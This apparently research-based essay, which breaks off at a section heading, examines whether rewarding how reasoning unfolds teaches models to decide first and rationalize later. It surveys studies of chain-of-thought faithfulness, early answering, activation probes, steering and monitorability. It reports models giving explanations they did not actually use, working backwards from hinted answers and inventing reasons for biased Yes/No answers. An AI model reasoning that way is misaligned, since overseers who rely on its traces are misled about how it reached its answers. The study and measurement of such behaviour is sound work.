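# Do rewards on how reasoning unfolds teach models to decide first and rationalize later?

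## The question, and what deciding first would mean

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate text, called a chain of thought or a trace, before it gives an answer. A trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The technique dates from 2022, when researchers noticed that language models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and arithmetic if the prompt told them to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to do this without being told to, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts. The model takes its own trace as input while it writes, so every sentence can influence what follows, including the answer, though researchers disagree about how often this happens.

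Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a question, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores attempts at the same question against one another. The training run in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sampled 16 traces per question. Trace *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, then receives an "advantage":

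*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update raises the probability of the tokens in traces with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Two other terms keep each update small and the model close to a reference version of itself. Suppose 4 of the 16 traces reach the right answer and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct trace gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

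DeepSeek-AI rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, but not the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning traces also grew longer and included more checking and backtracking, though DeepSeek-AI did not directly reward either change.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such rewards are reliable and hard to cheat as long as the answer checker is sound, but that they are sparse, because they give one number for the whole trace and don't show which steps helped. A process reward depends on how the reasoning unfolds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a trace as a sequence (*x*, *z*₁, …, *z*_T, *y*), where *x* is the question, the *z*'s are the steps and *y* is the answer. An outcome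 reward is then a function *R*(*x*, *y*), and a process reward assigns a value to each step given the steps before it.

Traditional process rewards come from a second neural network that grades each reasoning step. Training this grader requires step-by-step labels, which are expensive and scarce, and the model being trained can learn to score well without doing what the designers wanted, which is called reward hacking. Because of this risk, DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models, either outcome or process, for its reasoning tasks. Newer process rewards are computed from the model's own uncertainty at each point, or from the probability it gives to an answer as the reasoning trace continues. Researchers usually measure that probability by cutting the trace off and making the model answer immediately. The successive probabilities form a belief trajectory.

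Designers want such signals partly because GRPO can stop providing a training signal on questions the model can already solve. If all 16 traces are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *ERR+*, noting that correct answers can come from tidy or rambling reasoning and that a right-or-wrong reward cannot favour either. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that outcome rewards improve answers without accounting for how the model reached them.

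### Why rewarding early settling might backfire

The worry begins with an observation about correct traces. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) sampled many traces per question on a mathematics benchmark and a general-knowledge one. At each step they measured how likely the model found the trace's own final answer, compared with the answers other traces had reached. Correct traces moved close to their final answer in the early to middle steps and stayed there, while incorrect ones fluctuated more and converged late. Zhang and colleagues concluded that early convergence and stability "can serve as effective reward signals". Jiang's group looked instead at entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Correct traces showed more and deeper drops in entropy, which the group describes as "decisive commitment" and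 rewards. *ETR* (2026) also rewards uncertainty that falls from step to step.

Written out, the argument against such rewards goes like this:

1. Before any training on the new reward, correct traces tend to settle earlier and waver less than wrong ones.
2. Designers therefore reward early settling or low wavering.
3. Training strengthens whatever earns the reward, by whichever route is easiest to learn.
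4. Solving a problem faster is hard. Fixing an answer at the outset and writing towards it is easy, and it produces the same steady trajectory.
5. So training may yield models that decide first and then write a justification.

The move from step 1 to step 2 treats the correlation between early settling and correctness as causal. Easy questions could produce both early settling and correct answers. Jiang's group pooled traces from all the AIME problems before sorting them into correct and incorrect, so the correct set must contain more traces from the easier problems, where a model would be less uncertain anyway. Zhang's group used only questions on which the model gave more than one final answer, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. GRPO compares only traces on the same question, so the relevant evidence is whether early settling correlates with correctness within a single question.

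The correlation also has troubling exceptions, in which uncertainty falls as the model settles on a wrong answer. On 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found 93.2% accuracy for traces whose uncertainty fell at every step and 81.7% for the rest. But the total fall in uncertainty was larger in wrong traces than in right ones, because some traces converge quickly on a wrong answer. In one set of 300 traces, uncertainty fell steadily in 221, and 69 of those were wrong.

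The argument could fail at step 4. Jiang's bonus goes only to traces with a correct final answer, so a model that commits at once to a wrong answer gets no bonus. Under a condition like that, deciding first increases the reward only on questions the model can answer without the trace. On questions that need working out, it lowers accuracy, which loses more reward than the bonus adds. The reward from Zhang's group uses no answer key, so it lacks this protection. Whether step 4 holds therefore depends largely on the exact reward formula and on how hard the training questions are.

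Gai's group looked at belief trajectories and drew the opposite conclusion. Traces with high confidence from the start contained more logical flaws, so the group built a reward that penalizes early confidence. Researchers are thus training models in opposite directions based on correlations. Traces also may not have been faithful accounts of a model's reasoning even before process rewards were applied. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces. A fair test of a process reward therefore compares a model trained with it to one trained on outcomes alone.

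### Early commitment is not yet rationalization

The commitment point of a trace is the point after which the model's answer no longer changes. Early commitment means this point is at or near the start. Early commitment is not necessarily deceptive. For example, a model that can answer 7 × 8 without written reasoning would answer 56 if asked at any point in the trace, including before the first word.

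Real benchmarks show the same thing on a larger scale. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, it compared how well the final answer could be recovered from the model itself, through its internal activity or a forced answer, with how well a second language model could infer it from the trace so far. On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly call for recall, the final answer was often recoverable near the start, long before the second model could infer it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both measures started low and rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between the two rates of increase was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227.

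Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the largest model had its answers available earliest, which Boppana and colleagues attribute to greater stored knowledge. This makes it harder to blame a reward for early commitment, because training that makes a model better at answering its questions will also make it commit earlier.

Rationalization is a stronger charge than deciding first. A model rationalizes when its reasoning supports an answer it had already fixed and would not have changed, whatever the reasoning showed. Suppose a model starts with 56 and then writes 7 × 7 + 7 = 56. That line is a real check if a different result would have led the model to revise its answer; otherwise it is rationalization. The text and the belief trajectory are the same in both cases.

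Writing out reasoning for 7 × 8 after the answer is fixed wastes a few tokens. Such reasoning matters more when it conceals where the answer came from. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish redundant reasoning, which is merely unnecessary, from what they call shortcut reasoning. In one of their tests, the question opens with a hint that a Stanford professor thinks a given answer is correct. A trace counts as a shortcut if the model answers correctly with this hint and incorrectly without it. Confidence tended to be high from the early steps of these traces, but it rose gradually in traces that did not depend on a hint.

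A hint is not always necessary. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered No 198 times out of 200, with a sensible argument about hemispheres. It also answered No 126 times out of 200 to the reverse question, for which the correct answer is Yes. In the printed example, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Across 4,834 such pairs, the share showing this pattern ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

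Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the model may not have decided first. Rewording a question may change which facts the model retrieves, and those facts may then lead to a different answer. But they also found signs of the bias in the model's internal activity before the reasoning began. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) goes further, using a simple classifier to predict the model's answer from activity that precedes the reasoning trace. Pushing the activity along the direction the classifier uses changes the answer far more than an equally large push in unrelated directions. So at least sometimes, an answer present at the start helps determine the answer at the end.

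### Three senses of faithfulness

A trace is faithful, loosely, if it accurately shows how the model got its answer. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes temporal, logical and causal faithfulness, and a trace can be faithful in one sense but not another.

Temporal faithfulness concerns whether the model keeps writing after its answer is fixed. In one grade-school problem about a dragon, a model first reached 1,200, then subtracted the dragon's reach and corrected itself to 200. Everything up to the correction helped produce the answer, and only the restatement that followed was what Parekh and Goyal call theater. Unlike the definition above, theirs places the commitment point where the model, told to stop, first gives the *correct* answer. By either definition, four lines explaining 7 × 8 fail the temporal test, though they do no harm.

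Reasoning is logically faithful if the stated steps entail the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) includes a trace whose statements point to option B but whose answer is D. That is a logical failure no matter when the model settled on D. Gai's group counted five kinds of flaw and found that this one, a conclusion that conflicts with the preceding text, was the most common on all four of its benchmarks. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) rightly distinguishes such failures from post-hoc reasoning, because a justification written after the fact can be valid.

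Causal faithfulness requires that the steps produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an explanation that fails this test. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel internal paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. That method does give 95, so the explanation is logically sound, but the model had not used it. The explanation came on request, after the answer, so it is not a trace in the strict sense. By contrast, on a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal activity for the intermediate step the model had written, the square root of 64. On a harder problem with a hinted answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, finding steps that would lead to the hint.

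The wording of a trace is a poor guide to how much it affects the answer. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* measured the correlation between how well a trace's concepts matched the problem and how strongly the trace affected the answer. It was between 0.04 and 0.12 on three datasets, where 0 means no association. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable trace without hurting performance. Extra tokens can let a model do more computation even if their meaning contributes nothing.

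Process rewards on the belief trajectory affect when a model commits to an answer, whereas rationalization means that the written reasoning did not cause the answer. Text written after the answer is fixed cannot have produced it, so a very early commitment is evidence against a causal role for the reasoning that follows. A late commitment is much weaker evidence that the reasoning did cause the answer, because the model's belief may rise as it writes for reasons the text does not mention.

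### Three example traces

Three invented traces allow reward designs to be compared on equal terms. Each ends in the same correct answer and has one rival answer. The numbers give the model's belief in the correct answer at six evenly spaced checkpoints, from before any reasoning text to the end of it. Beliefs in the two answers sum to 1, so 0.10 for the correct answer means 0.90 for the rival.

| Trace | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Commitment point |
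|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARLY | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | checkpoint 1 |
| GRADUAL | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.99 | checkpoint 4 |
| WAVERING | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.99 | checkpoint 6 |

The favoured answer is whichever has belief above 0.5. It never changes in EARLY, changes once in GRADUAL and changes five times in WAVERING. Parekh and Goyal's definition would place WAVERING's commitment at checkpoint 2, where a forced answer would already be correct, even though belief later falls back to 0.20. EARLY's numbers could come from a recalled multiplication fact, a good first guess followed by a genuine check, or an answer copied from a hint.

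An outcome reward gives all three traces 1, so in a GRPO group of just these three, every advantage is zero. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for EARLY alone changes the rewards to 1.1, 1 and 1, and the advantages to +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. A bonus of 0.01 gives almost the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's size. If a fourth trace with a wrong answer and a reward of 0 joins the group, the 0.1 bonus matters much less: EARLY gets +0.72, GRADUAL and WAVERING get +0.50 each, and the wrong trace gets −1.72. Under this form of GRPO, a small preference for early settling therefore has the most influence on questions the model already answers correctly every time.

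## How researchers find the point where a model has decided

The belief numbers for EARLY, GRADUAL and WAVERING are made up. To get them from a real trace, researchers either interrupt the model and make it answer, or train a classifier on its internal activity as it writes.

### Early answering

The interruption method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether models depend on the reasoning they write. If a model gives the same answer after a tenth of its trace as after all of it, the rest probably didn't produce that answer. The researchers also planted mistakes in traces to see whether the answers changed.

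Early answering now usually works like this:

1. The model writes a complete trace and gives its final answer.
2. Researchers split the trace into sentences or paragraphs.
3. They cut it after the first piece, add the marker that ends the reasoning, and add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
4. They record the answer the model gives and how much probability it puts on that answer.
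5. They repeat this with two pieces, three pieces and so on, and also with no trace at all.

The commitment point is the earliest cut at which the forced answer matches the final one and continues to match at every later cut. For multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues convert the model's scores for the letters A to D into probabilities that sum to 1. Open-ended answers are harder to compare because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "3/2" and "1.5". In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) let the model write up to 64 tokens and use algebra software to compare the result with the final answer.

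A trace of 500 sentences needs 501 forced answers. That is practical for a study of a few thousand traces, but awkward while a model is serving users. Reading the answer from the model's internal activity takes much less compute.

### Reading the answer from internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from these activations. Boppana and colleagues cut traces at random points and trained probes to predict which letter the model would eventually choose. Probes that used a single token's activations did little better than chance, but probes that combined activations from the whole trace so far, and learned how much weight to give each token, worked well.

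Gemini 2.5 Flash read the partial traces for comparison. It could reply "N/A", which made it less likely to solve the question itself. For DeepSeek-R1, probes had shown a large gap between model and text on recall questions and almost none on science questions. Forced answers showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.505 on recall and 0.010 on science. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and a forced answer changes the model's input, which may change its behaviour.

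Two DeepSeek-R1 traces illustrate the contrast. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. Before the model wrote anything, the probe's confidence in option B was over 90%. It stayed steady while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other question asked what a print statement would output in Python 3. The probe's top answer was again B, which follows the rules of Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the model began discussing the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. A researcher who treated 90% confidence as the point of decision would have recorded a decision that the model later reversed.

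If such traces were purely performative, expressions of doubt should be as common when the model is sure as when it isn't. Boppana and colleagues checked this on 522 of DeepSeek-R1's recall traces. In 215 of them, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. Those traces contained 2.0 reconsiderations, realizations or backtracks per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. The abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large belief shifts is too strong for a roughly twofold difference.

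The timing of reconsiderations gives even less support. In DeepSeek-R1's recall traces, they were twice as common in the ten steps after a belief shift as in other stretches. This pattern disappeared on the science questions, and in GPT-OSS reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially with the length of the window. So a "wait" in a trace makes it somewhat more likely that the model was unsure, but is a poor guide to when its belief shifted.

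The probes show that much of the later text is unnecessary for getting the answer. On recall questions, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the science questions, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens for the same relative accuracy.

### One sentence often carries the jump

Scalena and colleagues looked for the sentence that does the most to settle the answer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. After each sentence they measured the model's confidence by early answering, and then found the largest increase:

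Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

*i*\* = the sentence with the largest Δᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the confidence after the first *i* sentences. The group calls *i*\* the commitment boundary. Confidence rises most steeply there, so it can differ from the commitment point, where the answer last changes. In WAVERING the two coincide at checkpoint 6, where belief rises from 0.30 to 0.99. GRADUAL has no clear boundary because belief rises by 0.20 three times in a row.

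Most real traces had a clear boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%, depending on the benchmark.

The group then tested whether the text on either side of the boundary mattered. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, they picked a share of the numbers at random, changed each by between 1 and 5, and forced the model to answer. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

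The text after the boundary has some influence on the answer, since 28% of answers changed when half the numbers in it were wrong. Scalena and colleagues nevertheless call this text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. They also tested the earlier and later text differently. When they corrupted the earlier numbers, they deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text in which to recover, but they left the earlier reasoning intact when they corrupted the later numbers. This difference alone could make the earlier text look more important.

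Models often tried out other answers before the boundary. Many of gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces contained at least one confident guess that the model later dropped, and these traces were more than twice as long as the rest (688 tokens against 306). Separate traces on the same problem tended to contain the same discarded guesses, which suggests that the guesses were a response to the problem, since random noise would produce different ones each time. The wording of the traces was less informative, because sentences opening with "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it.

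The group also dropped traces from questions that the model already answered correctly without a trace, and traces that raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. These filters suit a study of which sentence produces an answer that the model couldn't otherwise give, but they remove the clearest early deciders. Both would exclude EARLY, whose belief starts at 0.90 and ends at 0.99. The second filter should also remove most traces in which a model settles on a wrong answer and stays there. The boundary positions therefore describe questions on which reasoning helped, and they can't show how often models decide at the outset. If a process reward taught a model to decide first, the filters would drop many of its traces, and a comparison of the remaining traces could miss the change.

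The filters may also explain a disagreement about difficulty. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family affects the boundary more than task difficulty does. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a large effect of difficulty. They measured how uncertain three models were about their forced answers on 100 coding, mathematics, science and logic problems. The drop in uncertainty came 30–34% of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52–56% on hard ones. Dropping questions that a model can answer unaided removes many of the easiest ones, which narrows the range of difficulty and could make its effect look smaller.

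Xu and colleagues also describe the drop as abrupt, but their averaged curve is poor evidence for this. They aligned the traces at their steepest falls before averaging, which would make almost any set of falling curves look abrupt. They also found that earlier drops went with correct answers (correlations between −0.26 and −0.45). Each correlation pools easy and hard problems, which weakens it as evidence, just as it weakens the case for rewarding early settling.

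### Answers present before the first word

To find models that decide at the outset, researchers have to look inside them before the reasoning trace begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* did this with five small models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions but not to produce long reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement about sports is plausible, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a conclusion follows in a short logic puzzle.

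The probe takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning starts, and compares their averages:

*w* = average for questions the model went on to answer yes − average for those it answered no

A new question gets a high score if its activations point in the direction of *w*. The standard measure of such a score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores above a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For all five models the AUC was at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social judgments. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sports and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. Logic was also the task where writing out the reasoning helped most overall. It raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for instance, from 65.4% to 89.6%.

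To test whether this direction affects the answer, the experimenters steered the models. They added a multiple of *w* to the activations *x* at every token the model generated:

*x*′ = *x* + α*w*

A positive α pushes the model towards answering yes, and a negative α towards no. In one sports example, the unsteered model gave a true reason and the right answer. When steered, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave the wrong answer.

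GPT-5-mini classified traces in which steering had produced a wrong answer. In a random sample of 200, it found false premises in 155 (78%). In 47 of these (24% of the sample), the false premises supported the answer, as in the Messi example. In the other 108, the answer didn't follow even from the false premises, so the reasoning was incoherent. Another 40 traces had true premises and an answer that didn't follow from them, and GPT-5-mini mistakenly labeled the remaining 5 as sound. When it classified the same traces again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label.

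The steering also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly rather than by changing an earlier decision. The result is weaker still for reasoning models. On gpt-oss-20b, steering changed answers hardly more often than random pushes did, even for anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. In that model, an answer that the probe could read before the trace began could still have little effect on the final answer.

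A simpler test, editing the reasoning trace, shows how firmly the small models held their early answers. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so most answers didn't depend on the trace. But a trace edited to imply the opposite conclusion changed 52–78% of answers on the anachronisms task, where the early answer was easiest to read. Because the models often gave up their early answer when the text argued against it, their behavior falls short of rationalization.

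The results are very different for questions that need calculation. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had two small Qwen 2.5 models each solve 200 grade-school math problems and forced them to answer after every step. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Steps of the trace kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
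| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

Of the traces that eventually reached the right answer, only 3.5% for the smaller model and 4.1% for the larger one had it after the first step, or about four traces per model.

Most of the difference comes from the tasks. A model can recognize that an iPhone doesn't belong at the Battle of Iwo Jima without writing anything, but small models can't do several steps of arithmetic that way. Garcia also counts only traces that end correctly, so the percentages leave out any trace in which a model started with a wrong answer and then justified it.

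### Defending a first guess

Wan, Jia and Li (2025) looked for this kind of defence in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They first had models answer multiple-choice questions without a reasoning trace, and used the probability of each option to measure prior belief. They counted a belief as stronger when the probability was more concentrated on one option. Their main case was Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions.

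When Mistral had a strong prior belief, it wrote shorter traces, with more about the answer they supported and less about why the alternatives were wrong. These traces also supported the model's first choice more often. Reasoning rarely corrected answers that were confidently wrong. Overall, writing a trace lowered Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

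These are correlations, and Wan and colleagues computed many of them on averages over groups of questions, which tends to make them look stronger than they would across individual questions. A strong belief might also lead to a short, one-sided trace because the question is easy and there is little to add. That explanation fits less well when the model is confidently wrong, though the model may have lacked the right fact in those cases.

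For most commercial models, researchers have no access to activations. Arcuschin and colleagues get around this with their reversed questions, such as which of two places lies further south, asked both ways round. They sampled ten responses to each version from 15 models. A pair counts as implicit post-hoc rationalization, their name for reasoning that justifies an unstated bias towards Yes or No, if it meets three conditions:

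- The model's accuracy on the two versions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across similar questions, the model's answers lean towards Yes or No by at least 5% from an even split.
- The version with lower accuracy is the one whose correct answer goes against that lean.

DeepSeek-R1 met all three on 0.37% of pairs. Differences in recall could explain many of the flagged pairs. For the median model, 52% involved only changes in the facts cited, such as two release dates for the same film. But in 18% of the flagged pairs, the model cited the same facts both times and changed its argument, which differences in recall can't explain.

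More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the pattern slightly more often with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens than with 1,024. It often declined to answer for lack of information when the budget was small, but sometimes made up reasons for a Yes or a No when it was large.

The lowest rates deserve little weight because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their question pairs are still ambiguous, several times DeepSeek-R1's entire rate. The test also catches only one kind of bias. It misses a mistaken belief that leads a model to give compatible answers to both versions of a question.

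### What the measurements can get wrong

Forcing a model to answer always produces an answer, even when the model hasn't decided on one. Suppose a model can't yet tell which of four options is right but slightly favors C. Early answering will return C at every early cut. If the model then works out the problem and the answer is C, it will appear to have decided from the start.

Checking the confidence helps, since 0.30 on C is a weaker sign of a decision than 0.95. Scalena and colleagues count a forced answer as a guess only if confidence has passed the midpoint between its no-trace and full-trace levels. They also acknowledge that the phrase demanding an answer may push a model to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. Even high confidence can still change later, as the Python question showed. Early answering measures what a model would say if stopped, and researchers have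 to infer the decision from that.

Models don't always stop reasoning when researchers cut a trace short. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the marker that ends a trace partway through and let the model write its answer. Some models kept reasoning in the answer section, with more self-correction, and then wrote a second end marker. Across five benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did this in 16% or 28% of responses, depending on how the researchers chose the stopping point. QwQ-32B did it in 34% or 23%, and two other models did it less than 3% of the time.

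In the mathematics traces, the 14-billion-parameter model never kept reasoning after the stop when it had ended its own reasoning, but it did so about 40% of the time when the cut removed more than 90% of the trace. This is therefore most common at the earliest cuts, which matter most for claims about early commitment. If a model solves the problem after the cut, the researcher credits it with an answer it didn't have yet. Researchers can avoid this by taking the probabilities immediately after the answer phrase, as Boppana and colleagues do, instead of letting the model write freely.

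Corruption tests can also mislead researchers about where a model does its computing. Garcia found that, in small models, the parts of a trace where errors do the most damage are mostly those where the answer is written down, although researchers often assume they are where the computing happens. When worked solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", corrupting the last third lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. With only that line removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points.

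Garcia then put a wrong final line after correct reasoning. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer from that line in all 200 trials, while the 32B version did so in 1 of 100. In a milder version of the test, the 7B model followed the wrong answer 59% of the time when that answer came last and 2% of the time when it was in a header above the question.

This answer-format confound makes the commitment boundary harder to interpret. The sentence with the biggest jump in confidence may be the one in which the model first writes its result. After that, the model could simply copy the result when forced to answer, and corrupting numbers up to the boundary would sometimes corrupt the written result itself. Scalena and colleagues didn't separate these possibilities. These studies don't show how much the confound matters for gpt-oss-20b, which Garcia didn't test, and the effect had nearly vanished in the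 largest model tested. Masking every sentence that states the result, then forcing an answer, would help settle the question.

### Telling rationalization from redundancy

Researchers can't use early answering or probes to distinguish redundant reasoning from rationalization, because both can produce the same belief trajectory. They have to intervene and see how the answer and the reasons change.

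One test is to give the model good evidence against its first answer. On questions the model initially gets wrong, researchers can insert correct steps into the trace that lead to a different answer, without stating that answer, so the model can't just copy it. If the earlier reasoning was merely redundant, the model should change its answer. If it keeps the wrong answer and explains away the new steps, it is rationalizing. The trace-swapping experiment in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* is similar, but it gave misleading steps to models that had been right. On social judgments, only 10–38% of answers changed. The rest may have stayed the same because the models had already committed to them, or because the models correctly rejected a bad argument.

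In the reverse test, researchers change the answer through something unrelated to the merits, such as steering, a hint or the order of the question, and see whether the reasons change to fit. The 47 steered traces with coherent false premises are evidence of this kind, as are the reversed questions on which a model kept its facts but switched its argument. Such evidence is strongest when the trace never mentions what changed the answer.

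To study a process reward, researchers would run both tests on a model trained with it and on a counterpart trained only on outcomes. If the process-rewarded model commits to an answer earlier but revises just as readily when evidence contradicts that answer, the reward has made it faster or cut some redundant text. If it commits earlier and also stops revising, the reward has taught it to decide first and rationalize later.

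## What training on the final answer alone already does

Rewarding only the final answer already changes how models use their reasoning traces, so not every such change can be attributed to a process reward. For example, Gai's group found that outcome rewards amplified premature confidence on the number puzzle Countdown. Other studies disagree about whether outcome training makes traces matter less or more, partly because they measured different things.

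### The same model before and after training

The closest thing to a clean comparison comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning, on 40 tasks ranging from geometry to small sudokus. The reward depended on the final result. Before and after training, they cut traces off at every token and compared the probability of the final answer at that point, *p*ₖ, with its probability after the whole trace, *p*_T:

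CIR = average over all *T* tokens of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

CIR stands for "causal importance of reasoning". JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart, up to a maximum of 1 with the base-2 logarithms used here. Averaged over the five checkpoints that include some text, the scores are 0.01 for EARLY, 0.21 for GRADUAL and 0.28 for WAVERING.

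CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Where it ended near zero, Yu and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively decided before it wrote anything, though a model that stayed equally unsure throughout would also score zero. To check this, they trained the same model to answer directly, with no trace. On tasks where CIR ended low and a second model could not recover the answer from the trace, direct answering did better by 5 percentage points on average. On the remaining tasks, training with a trace did better by 18 points. So on many of the tasks, the model learned to find the answer without its trace but still wrote one.

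Outcome training didn't always weaken the link, and the model's starting point made a large difference. On eight tasks where CIR had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on reasoning traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, then applied the same outcome reward. Without those examples, CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning, and accuracy levelled off at around 30%. With 64 examples, CIR rose to about 0.4, and accuracy ended well above 30%. A model that can't yet write useful reasoning for a task seems to learn a shortcut that doesn't need it.

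In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested reliance on the trace more directly. Their models look at a picture, write out reasoning and rate the picture's quality. GRPO rewarded ratings that agreed with human ones, either in value or in how they ranked pairs of pictures. The researchers then gave each model a trace it had written about a different picture. The table shows the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings, where 1 means they put the pictures in the same order.

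| Model | With its own trace | With another picture's trace |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 7B, rewarded for close ratings | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 7B, rewarded for correct ranking | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 32B, rewarded for close ratings | 0.82 | 0.39 |

Before training, the wrong trace ruined the ratings. After training, the 7B models nearly ignored it, while the 32B model still largely followed it. Yet training had improved the traces. When the untrained 7B model received traces from the trained ones, its correlation rose from 0.60 to between 0.86 and 0.88. Someone who saw the better reasoning in a trained model's traces could easily assume that the model relied on it more.

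The 7B model didn't need its trace even before training, since replacing it with meaningless filler left the model's ratings no worse. A trace could still mislead the untrained model, and ignoring a description of the wrong picture is sensible. The change after training therefore doesn't mean that the model lost reasoning it needed. Still, the result fits a finding from *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which looked at how well traces serve someone monitoring a model. Outcome training made traces more useful for monitoring on some training data, but not by making models depend more on them.

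### Traces that disagree with their answers

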